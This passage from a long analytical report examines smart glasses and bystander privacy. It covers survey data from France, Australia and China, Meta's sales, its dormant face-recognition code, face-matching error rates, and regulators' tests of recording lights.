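Research on lifelogging cameras such as SenseCam examines something closer to continuous capture. *Encountering SenseCam* (Nguyen et al., 2009) used paratyping, in which volunteers went about their normal lives and gave a short questionnaire about the camera to people they had just dealt with, who posted it back. Respondents, in two North American and two European locations, would generally tolerate the camera for particular purposes. They preferred to know about the recording and agree to it, but were unlikely to ask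 anyone to delete it. Denning and colleagues point out that the researchers had presented the camera mainly as an aid for people with poor memory or sight, which may have made the answers more positive.

In *Privacy Behaviors of Lifeloggers Using Wearable Cameras* (Hoyle et al., 2014), 36 people spent a week wearing a camera that took photographs automatically. They worried about bystanders' privacy but reported almost no objections from bystanders. Some bystanders may not have realised what the device was, and the researchers heard about their reactions only from the wearers. Even so, the wearers reported no confrontation like the one at Molotov's.

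These studies make it hard to say that the public rejected Glass, if "the public" means most people who came near a wearable camera. Most of them seem to have wanted a courtesy they did not expect and would rarely have demanded.

### Attitudes in 2026

The broadest recent survey comes from France. In the last week of January 2026, the polling company Harris Interactive questioned 2,128 adults online for CNIL's research laboratory, using quotas to match the French population. Biéri (2026) reports in *How do the French view smart glasses?* that 67 per cent thought smart glasses threatened privacy, and 81 per cent thought the risk of someone filming them without consent was higher with glasses than with a phone. Nearly nine in ten would find it disturbing if someone filmed them with glasses without telling them.

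People were much less likely to raise the subject themselves. *Les Français et les lunettes connectées* (Potéreau and Gouttefangeas, 2026) reports that when the pollsters first asked everyone who had heard of the glasses what came to mind, almost half mentioned technology or innovation and only 2 per cent mentioned privacy. The pollsters then explained that the glasses contain cameras and microphones, and later asked whether people agreed that the glasses were a problem for privacy, giving photos taken without consent as an example. The 67 per cent is therefore the share who recognise the problem when somebody describes it, and is weak evidence of how many would think of it on meeting a wearer.

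The pollsters also asked how people would feel near someone wearing smart glasses in public, and let them choose up to three reactions. Fifty-eight per cent chose at least one negative reaction, most often mistrust, and 38 per cent chose at least one positive reaction. Among people who had tried such glasses, 62 per cent chose a positive reaction. Only 9 per cent of the sample had tried them, so most respondents were imagining both the glasses and the encounter.

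Of those who did not want a pair, 65 per cent told the pollsters they would have no use for one and 49 per cent said the price was too high. Only 22 per cent worried about the security of their own data, and 13 per cent about looking odd. These answers do not show how much concern for other people's privacy affects sales, because the list of reasons did not include it. Anyone who avoided the glasses out of consideration for strangers could only have ticked "other reason", which 2 per cent chose.

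Interviews are better for finding out how such feelings fit together. The sociologist Yann Bruna interviewed 22 people in France between March and August 2026 for the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the European Union's data protection authorities. *The connected gaze* covers seven users, whom he found mainly through online groups for owners, and fifteen non-users, whom he reached through personal contacts. Nearly all of them took "connected glasses" to mean Meta's Ray-Bans. Users liked filming from their own point of view without interrupting the moment to take out a phone. One man who had forgotten to bring his glasses on a beach walk found his phone a disappointing substitute.

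In a part of the report about filming to gather evidence, Bruna describes the non-users as caught between resistance and regret. They were uneasy about other people's glasses but could think of times when they would have liked a recording of their own. He also observes that the positions of watcher and watched increasingly overlap. Seven users from enthusiasts' groups cannot represent owners in general, and 22 interviews cannot show how common any view is. But unlike a single percentage, the interviews do show that a person who dislikes the glasses as a bystander may still want to wear them.

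*Exploring social perceptions of everyday smartglass use in Australia*, a larger Monash University study led by Fareed Kaviani, surveyed 608 owners and 429 non-owners online. It used a standard questionnaire on how socially acceptable people find a wearable device. Owners thought the glasses suited the image they wanted to have of themselves, while non-owners were more concerned about privacy and antisocial behaviour. ACS's *Aussies admit to dangerous antisocial smart glasses use* reports that 17 per cent of the owners admitted to recording people without consent or in places that prohibited it, so the non-owners' worry had some basis. The true share may be higher, because people tend to under-report behaviour they expect others to condemn.

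Kaviani's team recruited many owners, so their survey cannot show what Australians in general think. They also questioned owners and non-owners only once, so they cannot tell whether owning the glasses makes people more relaxed about them or relaxed people are more likely to buy them. If ownership changes minds, opposition should shrink as sales grow, but if the glasses only attract people who never minded them, the makers may run out of buyers.

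Wang and colleagues found a similar gap in a survey of 232 current or potential wearers and 293 bystanders in China. They described six situations, which varied in how private the place was and whether the people knew each other. Bystanders wanted more control over the sharing of footage, and more prior consent, than wearers were willing to give. In the most sensitive settings, between 65 and 90 per cent of bystanders said they would do something to protect themselves. These situations were imagined, and the SenseCam research suggests that far fewer people would act in practice, although a camera is more alarming in a changing room than in the everyday settings where people encountered SenseCam.

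The comparison with Glass predicts public feeling fairly well. People in three countries are uneasy about being on camera without knowing it, much as some of the customers in Seattle were in 2013.

### Dislike and sales

Glass is a poor guide to how later smart glasses would sell. EssilorLuxottica, Meta's partner in making the Ray-Ban Meta glasses, reported in its *Q4/FY 2024 Results* (2025) that two million pairs had been sold from their launch in 2023 to February 2025. Its *Q4/FY 2025 Results* (2026) reported sales of more than seven million pairs of AI glasses, across all its brands, in 2025 alone. Pero (2026), in *Smart Glasses Are a Hit Even as Privacy Concerns Pile Up*, reported that revenue from the glasses nearly doubled again in the second quarter of 2026.

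Meta's glasses film people at least as easily as Glass did, and bystanders find them harder to spot. If a threat to bystanders were enough to make a product fail, Meta's glasses should have failed too. The comparison cannot show which difference kept them from failing, because they were also cheaper, better looking and more useful than Glass, and had a familiar brand on the frame.

A simpler reason for the mismatch between attitudes and sales is that most people who object are not buyers. In the French survey, 36 per cent wanted smart glasses and about 1 per cent had them. A company could do very well by selling to a small part of that 36 per cent, even while two-thirds of the country thought its product a threat to privacy. Bystanders' dislike reduces sales only if it affects the wearer in some way, for example through embarrassment, a venue's ban or a manufacturer's fear of scandal.

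The backlash began to reach wearers in 2026. After videos emerged of men using the glasses to film and harass women, some people started calling them "pervert glasses". The Economist's *How tech firms hope to beat the backlash against ‘pervert glasses’* (2026) opens at an outdoor performance of *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, where a parent of one of the young actors accused the correspondent of secretly filming. He had lost the charging case a year earlier and was wearing the glasses only as sunglasses, but has felt creepy in them since. Bell (2026) reported in July, in *The Meta Glasses backlash is changing how (or if) people use them*, that online hostility was affecting other owners too.

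That looks more like the "Glasshole" period than the sales figures do, and sales growth has since slowed. EssilorLuxottica's *Chiffre d'affaires T3* (2026) reports that wearables revenue, which also includes its Nuance hearing products, grew 20 per cent in the third quarter. According to KSL's *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries*, a Reuters story, the company's share price had nearly halved from its record a year earlier, and analysts attributed the start of the fall partly to investors' concerns about privacy and sales expectations for the glasses.

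The backlash may have caused some of the slowdown, but some buyers may also have been waiting for the new models Meta announced in late September, or for Google to enter the market. Sales had also reached a level at which doubling again is hard. EconoTimes' *EssilorLuxottica Reports 20% Wearables Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds* (2026) cites the research firm Omdia, which counted 4.2 million AI glasses shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, 127 per cent more than a year before. That implies about 1.9 million from all makers in the first half of 2025. If EssilorLuxottica sold more than seven million in that whole year, it must have sold over five million in the second half. Growth in the second half of 2026 will therefore be measured against a much higher base, and Christmas sales will be better evidence of the backlash's effect than anything published so far.

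Public dislike may already have affected what Meta makes. A week before Meta presented its new range in September, Hall (2026) asked in *Meta's next smart glasses might not have a camera at all* whether the experiment with cameras was over. Meta then launched both a camera-free pair and new glasses with cameras. Buyers who want to avoid suspicion can now choose the camera-free pair, but bystanders still have to work out which kind they are looking at.

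### The Kodak and the camera phone

Meta expects people to get used to the glasses. Andrew Bosworth, the company's chief technology officer, suggested in a talk with journalists that public opinion would decide what privacy people can expect around smart glasses (Pero, 2026, *Meta Thinks 'Social Learning' Can Fix Smart Glasses' Privacy Problems*). This view suits a company that would rather not have legislators decide, but the history of earlier cameras gives it some support.

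In 1888 George Eastman began selling the Kodak, a hand-held box camera that cost $25 and came loaded with film for a hundred pictures. Until then, most photography had needed a tripod and a cooperative sitter. Now an amateur could photograph a stranger in the street, and newspapers complained about "Kodak fiends" who lay in wait for bathers. Some seaside resorts banned the cameras. In 1890 two Boston lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, argued for a legal right to privacy, citing instantaneous photography among their reasons. By 1900 Eastman's company was selling the Brownie for a dollar, and within a generation the snapshot was a normal part of family life.

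The camera phone went through something similar a century later. Sharp's model for the Japanese operator J-Phone went on sale in 2000, and gyms, schools and courts in many countries soon restricted camera phones. Samsung, which made them, kept them out of some of its own factories for fear of industrial spying. Saudi Arabia banned them altogether but lifted the ban in 2004, and it is now difficult to buy a phone without a camera.

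So early bans and public disgust don't reliably predict that a camera will disappear. People came to accept both cameras, while legislators and owners of premises restricted particular uses of them, partly because people had fought for limits. In 1902 New York's highest court refused to help Abigail Roberson, a young woman whose portrait a flour company had printed on thousands of advertisements without her consent. The public was outraged, and the next year the state legislature prohibited the use of a person's picture in advertising without written consent. South Korea required camera phones to make a sound when they took a picture, and in 2004 the United States Congress made it a crime to photograph people's private parts without consent on federal property. Gyms still keep phones out of changing rooms.

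People cite the Kodak and the camera phone because both succeeded. A list that also included Glass and the lifelogging cameras that small companies sold in the 2010s would be less encouraging for Meta, but nobody has compiled a complete list. The camera phone also had an advantage because people wanted phones anyway. Smart glasses share this advantage to some extent, since many people need glasses to see and others want headphones.

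However, a person has to aim a Kodak or a phone, while glasses, as CNIL observes, film whatever the wearer looks at. People got used to cameras that they could usually see in use, but they may not get used to one that they cannot tell from ordinary glasses.

*Surveillance wearables*, from Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, rejects the claim that phones, dashboard cameras and face recognition have left people with no reasonable expectation of anonymity. It cites a recent survey in which more than 85 per cent of Australians said their concerns about privacy had grown over five years. This is good evidence that people still care about privacy, but weaker evidence that they will refuse the glasses, because most of them continued to carry a phone with a camera while their concerns grew.

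### Getting used to recording, but not to identification

The history of the Kodak and the camera phone is about recording. Someone who photographed a stranger on a beach in 1890 had no practical way to learn her name, and neither did most people who took pictures with early camera phones. Even if the public comes to treat filming with glasses as it treats filming with phones, it may not accept glasses that tell the wearer strangers' names.

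Some of the evidence supports treating face recognition separately from cameras. The foster parent and the social worker in Seattle feared what would happen if somebody identified a person by their face, and getting used to cameras would not have made either fear less reasonable. Andrejevic considers face recognition the feature most likely to provoke a backlash, although he thinks its arrival in consumer devices is probably inevitable. Google has behaved as if it agreed about the risk, keeping face recognition out of both Glass and its new glasses.

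In the French survey, only 26 per cent of respondents chose face recognition as one of their main worries, while 57 per cent chose image rights and consent. This seems to suggest the opposite, but the pollsters allowed each person only two choices, and someone who worried most about consent may have meant consent to identification as well. Respondents were also thinking of glasses that film, since hardly anyone had encountered a pair that did more.

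People have accepted some uses of face recognition and not others, depending on who is identifying whom. Facebook suggested names for faces in its users' photographs for about a decade. When it shut the system down in 2021 and promised to delete more than a billion face templates, it said that over a third of its daily users had switched the feature on. Phone photo apps still sort pictures by face, and few users ask the people pictured for permission. Apps that name strangers, such as NameTag, have never been accepted in the same way. The glasses worn by the woman in the station fall between the two. Like a photo app, they recognise only people she has met, but they do it while the man is standing in front of her.

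## How recognising a face differs from filming it

Filming is finished once the camera has saved a picture. Before the woman in the station can hear a name, software has to process that picture in several more steps, and it also has to run most of those steps on the face of everyone else in view.

### From a picture to a name

The software starts with face detection, which locates faces in the image without identifying them. Phone cameras do this to decide where to focus. The software then crops each face and rotates and scales it so that the eyes and mouth fall in standard positions, a step called alignment. Next, a neural network converts the aligned face into a list of numbers called a face template. Engineers train the network on many photographs until pictures of the same person produce similar templates and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones.

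The phone app for Meta's glasses contained a separate model for each of these three steps when Buchodi examined it in June 2026. Each template had 2,048 numbers. The largest model took up 96 megabytes, so the whole system fits easily on a phone.

The software then compares the new template with those in the gallery. It helps to picture each template as an arrow in a space of 2,048 dimensions. Meta's code measured how closely two arrows, *a* and *b*, point in the same direction, using the cosine of the angle between them:

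similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The result is 1 if the arrows point exactly the same way and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Two photographs of one person almost never score exactly 1, because the light, the expression and the angle of the head change, so somebody has to choose a threshold, the lowest score that counts as a match. In *Face Recognition*, a talk on the tests that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs, Grother (2026) describes this choice as a policy decision for the system's owner. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more of the people the wearer knows.

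A score is not a probability that two pictures show the same person, according to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025). The woman would hear only a name, not whether the man's score was well above the threshold or barely over it.

The software looks up the name stored with the matching template only after a score reaches the threshold. Buchodi put the template of a 1970 portrait of the philosopher Michel Foucault in the app's gallery and ran the portrait through the system. The phone displayed "Recognized Michel Foucault". Buchodi had supplied that name as a label, since face recognition can only return names that somebody has already attached to a face.

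### Why strangers go through the same steps

The woman wants to know about one man, but nothing in the picture marks the other passengers as strangers. To establish that someone is not in the gallery, the software computes a template, searches the gallery and gets no score above the threshold. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, checked Meta's code and reported that it would work this way once switched on, converting every new face in view into numbers and comparing them with the whole gallery.

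This complicates any promise to recognise only people who have agreed. Even if all of the woman's acquaintances have consented to be in her gallery, her glasses still have to compute templates for everyone else on the platform. A register of people who had opted out would not solve the problem, because the software would have to compute someone's template to check whether they were on it. The register would also be a gallery itself, containing the templates of people who had asked not to be in one.

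Software can differ in how long it keeps a stranger's template. A maker could have the software delete the template within a fraction of a second, but Meta's dormant code saved it. When Buchodi ran the Foucault portrait against an empty gallery, the app stored the cropped face and its template in a folder called NameTagsPending, where they would survive a restart of the phone. When the gallery contained a match, the app added nothing to that folder, so it would have saved more from an encounter with a stranger than from one with an acquaintance.

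Buchodi interprets the folder's name to mean that the faces in it had yet to be identified. Meta may have wanted to ask the wearer later who somebody was, which would be a convenient way to build a gallery. Because the code is unfinished, it doesn't show whether a finished product would have kept these faces, or for how long.

### How often a stranger gets somebody else's name

Errors depend heavily on the size of the gallery. Suppose a wearer passes 500 strangers a day, and comparing two different people produces a false match once in a million comparisons. This illustrative rate does not describe any product. The expected number of false matches a day is the number of strangers times the gallery size times the false-match rate.

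With 300 acquaintances in the gallery, the software makes 150,000 comparisons a day and can be expected to produce 0.15 false matches, or about one a week. With a million people in the gallery, it makes 500 million comparisons and produces 500 false matches a day. About 37 per cent of the 500 strangers would match nobody, and the other 316 or so would each match at least one person. Showing only the best match for each stranger would still misidentify those 316.

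The sum assumes that the software compares each stranger once with one template per person, that none of the strangers is in the gallery, and that errors are independent and equally likely for every pair of people. Continuous capture breaks the first assumption. Meta's super-sensing prototype reportedly takes a photo every few seconds (Fortune, 2026), so the software could compare a passenger in the opposite seat hundreds of times on one journey. Photos of the same person tend to get similar scores, so the risk of a false match would grow, but not in proportion to the number of photos.

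When NIST tests searches of a gallery, it counts errors per search, not per comparison. ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that software from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15 per cent of the people who were in the gallery, at a setting where one in a thousand searches for people not in it produced a false match. At that rate, searching for 500 strangers a day would produce a false match every other day. Grother's slides on the trade-off between the two errors use a gallery of 12 million mugshots. If NEC's result came from a gallery of that size, its false match rate per comparison was roughly one in 12 billion, far lower than the one in a million in the example.

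Grother says such software improves regularly. To illustrate this, he added a 2004 portrait of himself to a gallery of 12 million other people and searched the gallery with other pictures of himself. In the 2026 version of this test, algorithms ranked the portrait first even when the search picture showed him in full profile, though for one other picture they did not rank it in the top fifty.

Searching a very large gallery is now technically feasible, at least with good pictures. But people passing a pair of glasses are often far away, badly lit and looking elsewhere. Grother warns that very small images can produce high match scores against the wrong person, and that turning the head raises both false matches and misses. NIST's best results are therefore a poor guide to how well glasses would work in a crowded station.

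The error rate also varies between groups of people. Grother shows results for one algorithm at a threshold that should have produced about one false match in 33,000 comparisons. Among men aged 20 to 35, the rate ranged from one in 24,000 to one in 1,550, depending on where they were born. In another example from NIST, searches for East Asian women produced false matches about 200 times as often as searches for European women. The gallery held more than three times as many East Asian women, which created more chances for a false match, but that explains only a small part of the gap. The problem may also affect small galleries, because a wearer's friends and relatives often share an age group and an origin with the people in her neighbourhood, and have siblings who look like them.

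A false match by a memory-augmentation device can corrupt its records as well as embarrass somebody. If the woman's glasses wrongly matched a stranger to the man whose mother was ill, they would file the stranger's conversation under the man's name. They might then prompt her to ask the man about the stranger's divorce the next time she met him.

### Whose faces are in the gallery

In the most limited design, the wearer enrols people herself. Her gallery stays small, and she has met everyone in it, so she could have asked each person for consent, though software cannot make her ask. Meta seems to have been considering a similar design by May 2026. *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026) reports that text in the company's app invited users to "remember the people you met".

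A company that runs a social network could instead fill the gallery with the wearer's contacts, so the glasses would work on the first day without her having to enrol anyone. However, somebody who accepted a friend request in 2012 did not agree to let the friend's glasses pick him out of a crowd. With 1,000 contacts, the illustrative error rate gives one false match every two days.

Meta also considered going further by letting wearers identify strangers who had a public account on a Meta service such as Instagram, according to Oman Observer's *Meta to add facial recognition technology to its smart glasses* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. Two of the New York Times's sources said that the feature would not let wearers look up just anyone. But if most people in a railway carriage have a public account, this option could still let a wearer identify most of them.

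The third design searches faces from across the web, as the commercial search engine PimEyes does. A person can be in such a gallery because her employer posted a staff photo or a friend posted wedding pictures, and she may never have heard of the company that holds her template.

The three designs can run on much the same software. Buchodi found that Meta's app kept its gallery on the phone, in a part of the system built to synchronise with other devices, so Meta could in principle have filled it remotely, though Buchodi did not see Meta send any faces. The code would have worked with either a gallery of people the wearer had enrolled or one that Meta supplied.

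### Harvard students on the Boston subway

In 2024, two Harvard students used Ray-Ban Meta glasses and PimEyes to identify strangers on the Boston subway. They named the project I-XRAY, and their video of it spread widely online. Meta responded by pointing to the glasses' recording light, according to Oman Observer. A passenger who noticed the light would have known that someone was filming her, but not that he was looking up who she was.

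The students chose what to put in their video, so it cannot show how often the search failed or found the wrong person. Google's new rules for app developers would not prevent a similar project, because a wearer can copy footage from the glasses and run a face search on it elsewhere.

### The NameTag affair

Meta considered face recognition for its first Ray-Ban glasses in 2021 but dropped the idea because of technical difficulties and ethical concerns. In May 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the company had returned to it. According to Engadget's summary, *Meta is reportedly working on facial recognition for its AI glasses*, Meta had discussed software that would scan bystanders' faces and identify them by name as part of super-sensing, and had thought about adding it to earphones with cameras.

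On 13 February 2026, the New York Times reported that Meta planned to release the feature, known internally as Name Tag, as soon as that year, according to four people involved. (It is unrelated to the NameTag app for Glass.) The newspaper also saw an internal document from May 2025, which proposed offering the feature first to people at a conference for the blind. The document recommended launching when critical campaign groups "would have their resources focused on other concerns".

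Meta told the newspaper that it was "still thinking through options" and would take a thoughtful approach. On the same day, EPIC (2026) wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and state authorities, urging them to stop the plan before the feature was released.

On 4 June WIRED reported that much of the system was already in the Meta AI app, the companion app for the glasses, which had been downloaded more than 50 million times. Horne writes that WIRED's reporters found Meta had added core components as early as January, so they were already on users' phones when the company said it was still thinking about it. The 50 million figure makes the affair sound larger than it was. Meta has sold far fewer pairs of glasses than that, so most of those phones probably weren't paired with glasses that could capture faces.

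Buchodi published the detailed analysis of the code that day and acknowledged that the feature did not appear for ordinary users, that the screen the alert should have opened was missing, and that the process had to be started by hand with a test photo. EFF confirmed that the code was there but called it "active", which is hard to reconcile with Buchodi's findings. EFF also cited another researcher, who added a face to the gallery by hand and found that the glasses then detected that face when it came into view. This test is better evidence than Buchodi's that the system worked, because the picture came from the glasses.

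Meta spokesperson Ryan Daniels said that the findings were "merely evidence" that the company was exploring such features, that "nothing has shipped to consumers" and that it had made no final decision. No feature that people could use had shipped, but the software had, and it was on consumers' phones. Meta also said that it was "not building a central face database", which addresses where it would keep templates but not whose templates it would keep.

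The next day, Meta updated the app, and EFF found that the recognition code, alerts, models and databases were gone. According to Constantin (2026), in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*, Meta had said that the feature "does not exist", and it denied that the timing of the removal was related to WIRED. The denial is hard to believe, because the components had been in the app for about five months and Meta removed them one day after a news report about them. A coincidence is still possible, since companies update their apps often. Meta would not tell WIRED whether it planned to bring the system back, or what it had done with any data from internal tests.

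Meta's response in 2026 resembled Google's response over Glass in 2013. Google refused to approve face recognition apps within weeks of a letter from Congress, and Meta withdrew its code after a news report and criticism from campaigners. No authority had ordered either company to act. However, Google published a rule for developers that critics could quote, while Meta deleted some software and made no commitment about the future.

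### What a name adds to a picture

Somebody who films a stranger on a train still doesn't know the stranger's name, which face recognition can supply. Nathan Freed Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union told The New York Times that face recognition threatens "the practical anonymity we all rely on". This anonymity is practical rather than absolute because a determined person could always follow a woman home from the station and find out who she was, but that takes an evening, and she might notice. Face recognition makes identifying her almost effortless. Malwarebytes' *Meta’s face-recognition code raises new concerns about smart glasses* (2026) stresses that the technology can work at a distance, in real time and without consent. People who go to an abortion clinic, a mosque or a meeting for alcoholics accept that others will see them there, but they rely on most of those people not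 knowing their names.

Recognition also links records that would otherwise stay separate. Ten videos from ten places, each with the same unknown man in the background, reveal little about him. Once software has recognised him in all ten, they become a record of where he goes and whom he meets. The software does not need his name, because his template connects the videos. If somebody supplies a name later, it applies to everything already stored. This is why the folder of unmatched faces in Meta's app is worrying. Buchodi observes that a developer who wanted to identify people retrospectively would collect this kind of data. The patent that Cox described has a friendlier purpose, making a film of a dinner party, but software that can recognise the guests at one party can also collect every appearance of one guest over several years.

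The danger is greatest for people who are hiding from somebody. A woman who has left a violent partner can change her address, telephone number and name, but not her face. If a stranger's photograph of her at a new workplace ends up online, her former partner could find out where she works by searching for her face. EPIC warned in its letter of "a grave risk to privacy, safety, and civil liberties".

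Limiting the gallery to people whom the wearer knows seems the safest rule in general, and it would protect most strangers, but it would not protect this woman from her former partner. He has met her and probably has hundreds of pictures of her. He could enrol her in a minute, and his glasses might then pick her out of a crowd where he would have missed her. If he shared the template, his friends' glasses could recognise her too. These are inferences from what stalkers already do, and nobody seems to have measured how much face recognition in glasses would add to the phones, tracking tags and social media accounts they use now.

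### "People have always recognised each other"

A defender of the woman in the station could reply that she does nothing new. People recognise each other all day without asking permission, and some have always had help. A Roman candidate for office walked about with a nomenclator, a slave who told him the names of the citizens he was about to greet. When Cato used one, Cicero said it was shameful that the slave knew the citizens better than Cato did. Cicero was mocking Cato's sincerity, and did not suggest that anyone had wronged the citizens.

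The reply works quite well in her case. The man told her about his mother, and he could expect her to remember. If she had written it in a diary and read the page before meeting him, few people would object. The reply also partly answers the worry about strangers, because human eyes and brains process every face on the platform too, and nobody minds because people forget most of those faces within seconds.

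The comparison with human memory works much less well for the other designs. A person who recognises somebody in the street has usually met them, so each had a chance to get to know the other. The passengers in Boston had never seen the students before. Memory also fades, and nobody can transfer it. The nomenclator could not have copied the faces in his head for a rival candidate, but anyone with access to a gallery can copy, sell or steal it, and a court can order its owner to hand it over.

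The comparison with human memory therefore supports, at most, glasses that recognise only people the wearer has met and enrolled, and that immediately delete every stranger's template. Recognition on request would be even closer to ordinary memory. If the woman asked her glasses for a name ten times a day, they might process ten faces instead of 500, and at the illustrative rate they would make about one false match a year. By contrast, Meta's reported plans for super-sensing included reminding wearers of a task when they saw a particular colleague, which requires the glasses to check every face that appears.

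A bystander would also have to take the deletion on trust, because glasses that immediately delete strangers' face data look the same from a distance as glasses that save it.

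## Recording lights and other ways of telling bystanders

A bystander cannot see what somebody else's glasses do with her face, so she depends on the signals that the maker builds into them. Most camera glasses have a recording light, which tells people that the device is capturing them. This notice is not the same as consent, because a passenger who sees the light come on may have no other seat to move to, and staying where she is doesn't mean she agrees to be recorded.

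Notice still matters because bystanders can't refuse a recording they don't know about. A signal helps only if they know what it means and see it in time to turn away or object.

Many people want to know when they are being recorded and would refuse consent. Bitkom's *Leitfaden zu smarten Technologien wie Smart Glasses* (2026), a guide from the German digital industry's association, cites a representative survey of Germans aged 16 and over. In it, 82 per cent thought it important that glasses clearly show when they are recording, and 76 per cent did not want other people to record them with such glasses at all. If both figures describe the same respondents, at least 58 per cent held both views, and a better light would mostly alert them to recording they object to.

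People could tell from the odd look of Glass that it had a camera, but Meta's glasses have an ordinary frame that gives a stranger no reason to look for a recording light. HateAid's *Big Brother is watching* (2026), which announced a criminal complaint over the sale of the glasses in Germany, describes them as a working camera that looks like regular glasses. The campaign group wants binding design rules so that nobody can film people without their knowledge.

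### The Hamburg investigation

Regulators have complained about the recording light since Meta's first camera glasses in 2021. Ireland's data protection authority criticised it then, and Meta made it larger. The most detailed examination since is a 53-page report published on 10 September 2026 by the data protection authority in Hamburg, which is responsible for Meta and Google in Germany.

According to PPC Land (2026), the investigators mainly studied the first-generation Ray-Ban Meta Wayfarer, released in 2023. They set up the glasses in a laboratory, intercepted the companion app's network traffic on an Android phone, took the frame apart to inspect its memory chip, and asked Meta for the data it had logged. They could not read the chip, and encryption hid most of the traffic, so they could not establish everything the glasses store and send.

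They had no such difficulty with the first-generation light, which they compared with the one on the second generation. For a photo, the first-generation light flashed brightly for about a second. During a video, it alternated between dim and bright, while the second-generation light alternated between dark and bright, which made it somewhat easier to notice. When the wearer asked Meta's assistant about her surroundings, the first-generation light glowed only dimly. The second-generation light did not come on at all, even though the assistant needs a picture to answer such a question.

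The investigators found the light practically invisible outdoors or in direct sunlight. *Datenschutzbehörde sieht bei Meta Smart Glasses Risiko für heimliche Aufnahmen* (Nicolaus, 2026) reports that only people standing close to the wearer and looking almost straight at the glasses could regularly spot it. The authority did not state the distances and angles it had tested, so nobody else can repeat the test or work out how close a bystander needs to be. *Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor erheblichen Risiken* (Reuter, 2026) quotes the authority's conclusion that the light alone does not inform people sufficiently, and that wearers would also have to speak to them or display a pictogram.

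Another German authority, the Federal Network Agency, disagrees. The agency, which can ban recording devices disguised as everyday objects, inspected several models at various distances and in different light. Nicolaus (2026) reports in *Debatte um Smart Glasses* that the agency thought a bystander up to five metres away could clearly tell that the device was recording. The agency would not show Nicolaus its records and has no plans to publish them.

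The authorities may disagree partly because they tested different functions. The agency described recording, whereas Hamburg's worst result concerned questions to the assistant. An official who inspects the glasses also knows that they have a light and where to look. Tom's Guide's *This is the blink-and-you'll-miss-it sign that Meta glasses are recording* also found the light visible in daylight, but warned that people who don't own a pair won't know what to look for. However, Schäfer's *Ray-Ban Meta* reports that the Dutch consumer association Consumentenbond found the light insufficient in its own tests. Hamburg's account is more useful than the agency's because it distinguishes between functions, but neither authority has published enough to establish how far away the light is visible.

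The Hamburg investigators also found database tables with names such as "face" and "face_group" in the app's storage. All were empty, and the investigators could not confirm that face recognition was running. Buchodi's June analysis of the app's code shows what Meta might have used such tables for. Nothing suggests that the light would have looked different if Meta had switched recognition on.

### Protecting the light from the wearer

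A recording light is no use if the wearer can hide it, so Meta's glasses are supposed to disable the camera when something covers the light. Investigators in Hamburg and at Consumentenbond found that wearers could defeat this safeguard. Fortune reported that in July 2026 Meta announced an update to the second-generation glasses that also disables the camera if they detect that someone has tampered with or destroyed the light. A further fix followed in late August, according to Android Authority's *Meta fixes distressingly obvious smart glasses recording LED loophole* (2026). Meta is also taking legal action against companies that sell accessories for hiding the light.

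The Hamburg report appeared after both updates, but the authority had done some of its testing as early as autumn 2025, and mostly on the older model. It is therefore unclear which of the weaknesses it found remain. The updates should at least stop casual cheating, but they don't help a bystander who never notices a working light.

### Whether people notice

Brian X. Chen of the New York Times took 200 photos and videos with Ray-Ban Meta glasses on trains, on hiking trails and in parks. Nobody looked at the recording light or confronted him, according to his account as quoted in Pixel Envy's *Meta’s Ray-Bans Are Alarming for Privacy in Private Spaces, Not in Public*. Chen was not surprised, since it is rude to stare at a stranger's glasses. He could not know whether anyone had noticed and kept quiet, as many people did around earlier wearable cameras.

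Wearers doubt that the recording light reliably alerts bystanders. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey of research on the devices, summarises a study in which 15 people kept diaries about their camera glasses for two weeks and then gave interviews. Participants said that glare, distance and crowds could hide the light, and that people unfamiliar with the glasses might not understand it. This left the wearers to explain themselves. The study did not measure how many bystanders saw the light.

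A controlled experiment on laptop webcams comes closer to measuring this. In *Somebody's Watching Me?* (2015), Rebecca Portnoff and colleagues switched on the light beside the camera while people worked. Forty-five per cent noticed it when working on the computer, but only 5 per cent did when working on paper in front of it. People in conversation look at each other's faces, so the man in the station might be more likely to notice a light than the people working on paper were, though somebody reading on a train probably would not be.

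Even software designed to find light signals sometimes misses them. The same survey describes BystandARIA, which analyses video from a pair of research glasses to find light signals from bystanders. It was 85 per cent accurate in controlled tests, and lighting, distance and movement affected its accuracy.

People may also want something more convincing than a light. *Rethinking Privacy Indicators in Extended Reality* (2025) describes an earlier study whose participants found status lights too subtle and strongly preferred a physical shutter that covers the camera. An unlit light could mean that the camera is off, that the light is broken or that the wearer has covered it. Bystanders can see that a closed shutter blocks the lens, although it does not stop the microphone from recording.

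### A light that never goes out

A recording light informs bystanders by changing. When it comes on, they can object to that photo or video. This doesn't work with continuous capture. If glasses took a photo every five seconds and flashed each time, they would flash 720 times an hour. A steady light would be less irritating, but it would look the same whether a bystander was saying hello or mentioning his mother's operation, so he couldn't tell from it when to stop talking.

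A permanent light would still have some value. Like a sign on the door of a shop with security cameras, it would tell a bystander that the glasses record, and he could keep away or ask the wearer to take them off. But he would have to decide before he knew what they would talk about. In a railway carriage with several wearers, he would have nowhere to go.

Leaving the light off during continuous capture, as Meta's executives reportedly prefer, could be worse than having no light. Meta presents the light as its protection for bystanders, and people who have learnt to look for it will assume that glasses with the light off are not capturing anything. The second-generation glasses already mislead bystanders this way when the wearer asks the assistant a question.

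There is a reasonable argument for a light that does not come on every time a sensor is used. Bitkom points out that a camera can be on without recording. A light that came on whenever the glasses measured the brightness of a room would soon be meaningless to bystanders. Face recognition makes it hard to limit the light to storage, though, because such a light could stay off while the glasses told the wearer who was approaching.

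Some people might prefer a device that records less to one that better signals when it is recording. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* describes a study in which 150 people judged recording devices from videos. On some measures of privacy and social fear, a device that recorded only when speech triggered it did better than one that recorded continuously.

### Sounds, phone alerts and distinctive frames

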